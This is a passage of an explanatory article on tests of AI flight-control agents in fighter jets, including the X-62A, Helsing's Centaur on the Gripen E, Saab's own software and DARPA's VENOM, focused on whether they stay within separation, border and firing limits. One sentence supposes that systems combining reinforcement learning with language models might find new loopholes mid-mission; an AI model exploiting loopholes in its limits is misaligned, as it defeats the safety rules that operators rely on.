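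In a project called HAVE HEAT, the policy used a live infrared sensor to direct the X-62A towards a crewed T-38 jet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, human operators locked on to the target in the 2024 dogfights, while the software did so in the new tests. This removes one human check and introduces sensor error. An infrared sensor measures direction well but does not directly measure distance, which a separation limit depends on. Lockheed counted 27 intercepts but did not publish how close the aircraft came.

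HAVE HOLIDAYS, flown in the same month, was the project most relevant to hard limits but received the least attention. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that it included tests of "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits. The aircraft also carried software from an outside developer. Testing the two together is sensible because a filter that works only with its own designers' policy is of limited use. The Air Force has not said what the limits were, whether anyone tried to make the software break them, or how often the rules worked.

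### Centaur and Saab's own software

In Europe, the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an AI agent made by the German company Helsing, on a standard type of fighter, the Gripen E. Centaur flew three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Helsing trains the agent by reinforcement learning. The flights took place over the Baltic Sea with a safety pilot on standby, according to Airframer.

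On the third flight, Centaur manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen D at long range and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that they also cut off data from the command-and-control network in some scenarios. Missing data is a common cause of violations, so the test is relevant to whether Centaur stays inside limits, but Saab presented it as a test of how well Centaur adapts.

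At these ranges the 500-foot rule is rarely relevant, and the limits that matter are borders and permission to fire. Because the pilot controls the trigger, a bad recommendation does not by itself violate a firing limit. If the testers recorded every cue the pilot rejected and why, they would learn how often the software would have fired wrongly on its own.

Saab emphasises that it needs no experimental aircraft or dedicated military test range for this work. One reason, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), is that the Gripen E separates mission software from flight-critical functions, so updating Centaur does not alter the software that keeps the aircraft flying. That separation protects well against a loss of control, but it does not stop the aircraft from crossing a border in stable flight.

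AIN reports that Saab has also flown its own software on the Gripen E for about two years. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said on 30 October 2026 that the software was ready for operational deployment, and that the Swedish forces might need "months, or single digits of years" to adopt it. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes flights in which the software controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios. Neither account gives the number of engagements or how often the software violated engagement limits, so the claim that it is ready is Saab's own judgement.

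With a new computing centre, Saab can simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the time its older computers took to do so 1,200 times. If none of the billion flights contained a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would fall from 1 in 400 to 3 in a billion, but only for the simulator. Saab is also working on systems that combine reinforcement learning with large language models. Unlike a frozen flight network, these might find new loopholes during a mission.

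### VENOM and AI Reinforcements

VENOM, the American successor to the X-62A dogfights, began flying in the summer of 2026. The joint Air Force and DARPA project fits standard F-16s with a kit for AI control, and DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme supplies the policies. On the first autonomous flight, in July, a test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, handed control to the software, and resumed control to land.

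According to DARPA, the kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, so the aircraft's normal protection against excessive loads probably still works while the policy is flying. DARPA and the Air Force do not describe anything like the X-62A's 200 automatic trips. If the kit has none, only the pilot's switch, or filters the programme has not disclosed, can stop a violation.

VENOM's main advance is more realistic sensor data. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA's programme manager, told Aerospace America that policies on the X-62A had "perfect" information, while those on the new aircraft will use the same sensors as any operational F-16. With those sensors, a policy can misjudge where its opponent is, and so can a filter that uses the same radar. VENOM should therefore give better evidence about violations in service than the 2023 dogfights could, provided that DARPA releases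 the results. By early December 2026, DARPA had announced flights under AI control but no results from a dogfight.

The plan is to begin with dogfights, extend one-against-one fights beyond visual range, and then add wingmen until four aircraft fight four. Valpiani noted that wingmen must also keep clear of one another and follow the safety and training rules as a group. The number of separations to maintain grows quickly, because $n$ aircraft form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Two aircraft make one pair, four make six, and eight make 28. If each pair had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of coming too close during a fight, a four-against-four fight would have a 2.8 per cent chance of at least one violation.

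The policies will also face electronic warfare and use simulated missiles, so even the final stage will not test them with live weapons. DARPA then intends to transfer the policies to the uncrewed jets of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme.
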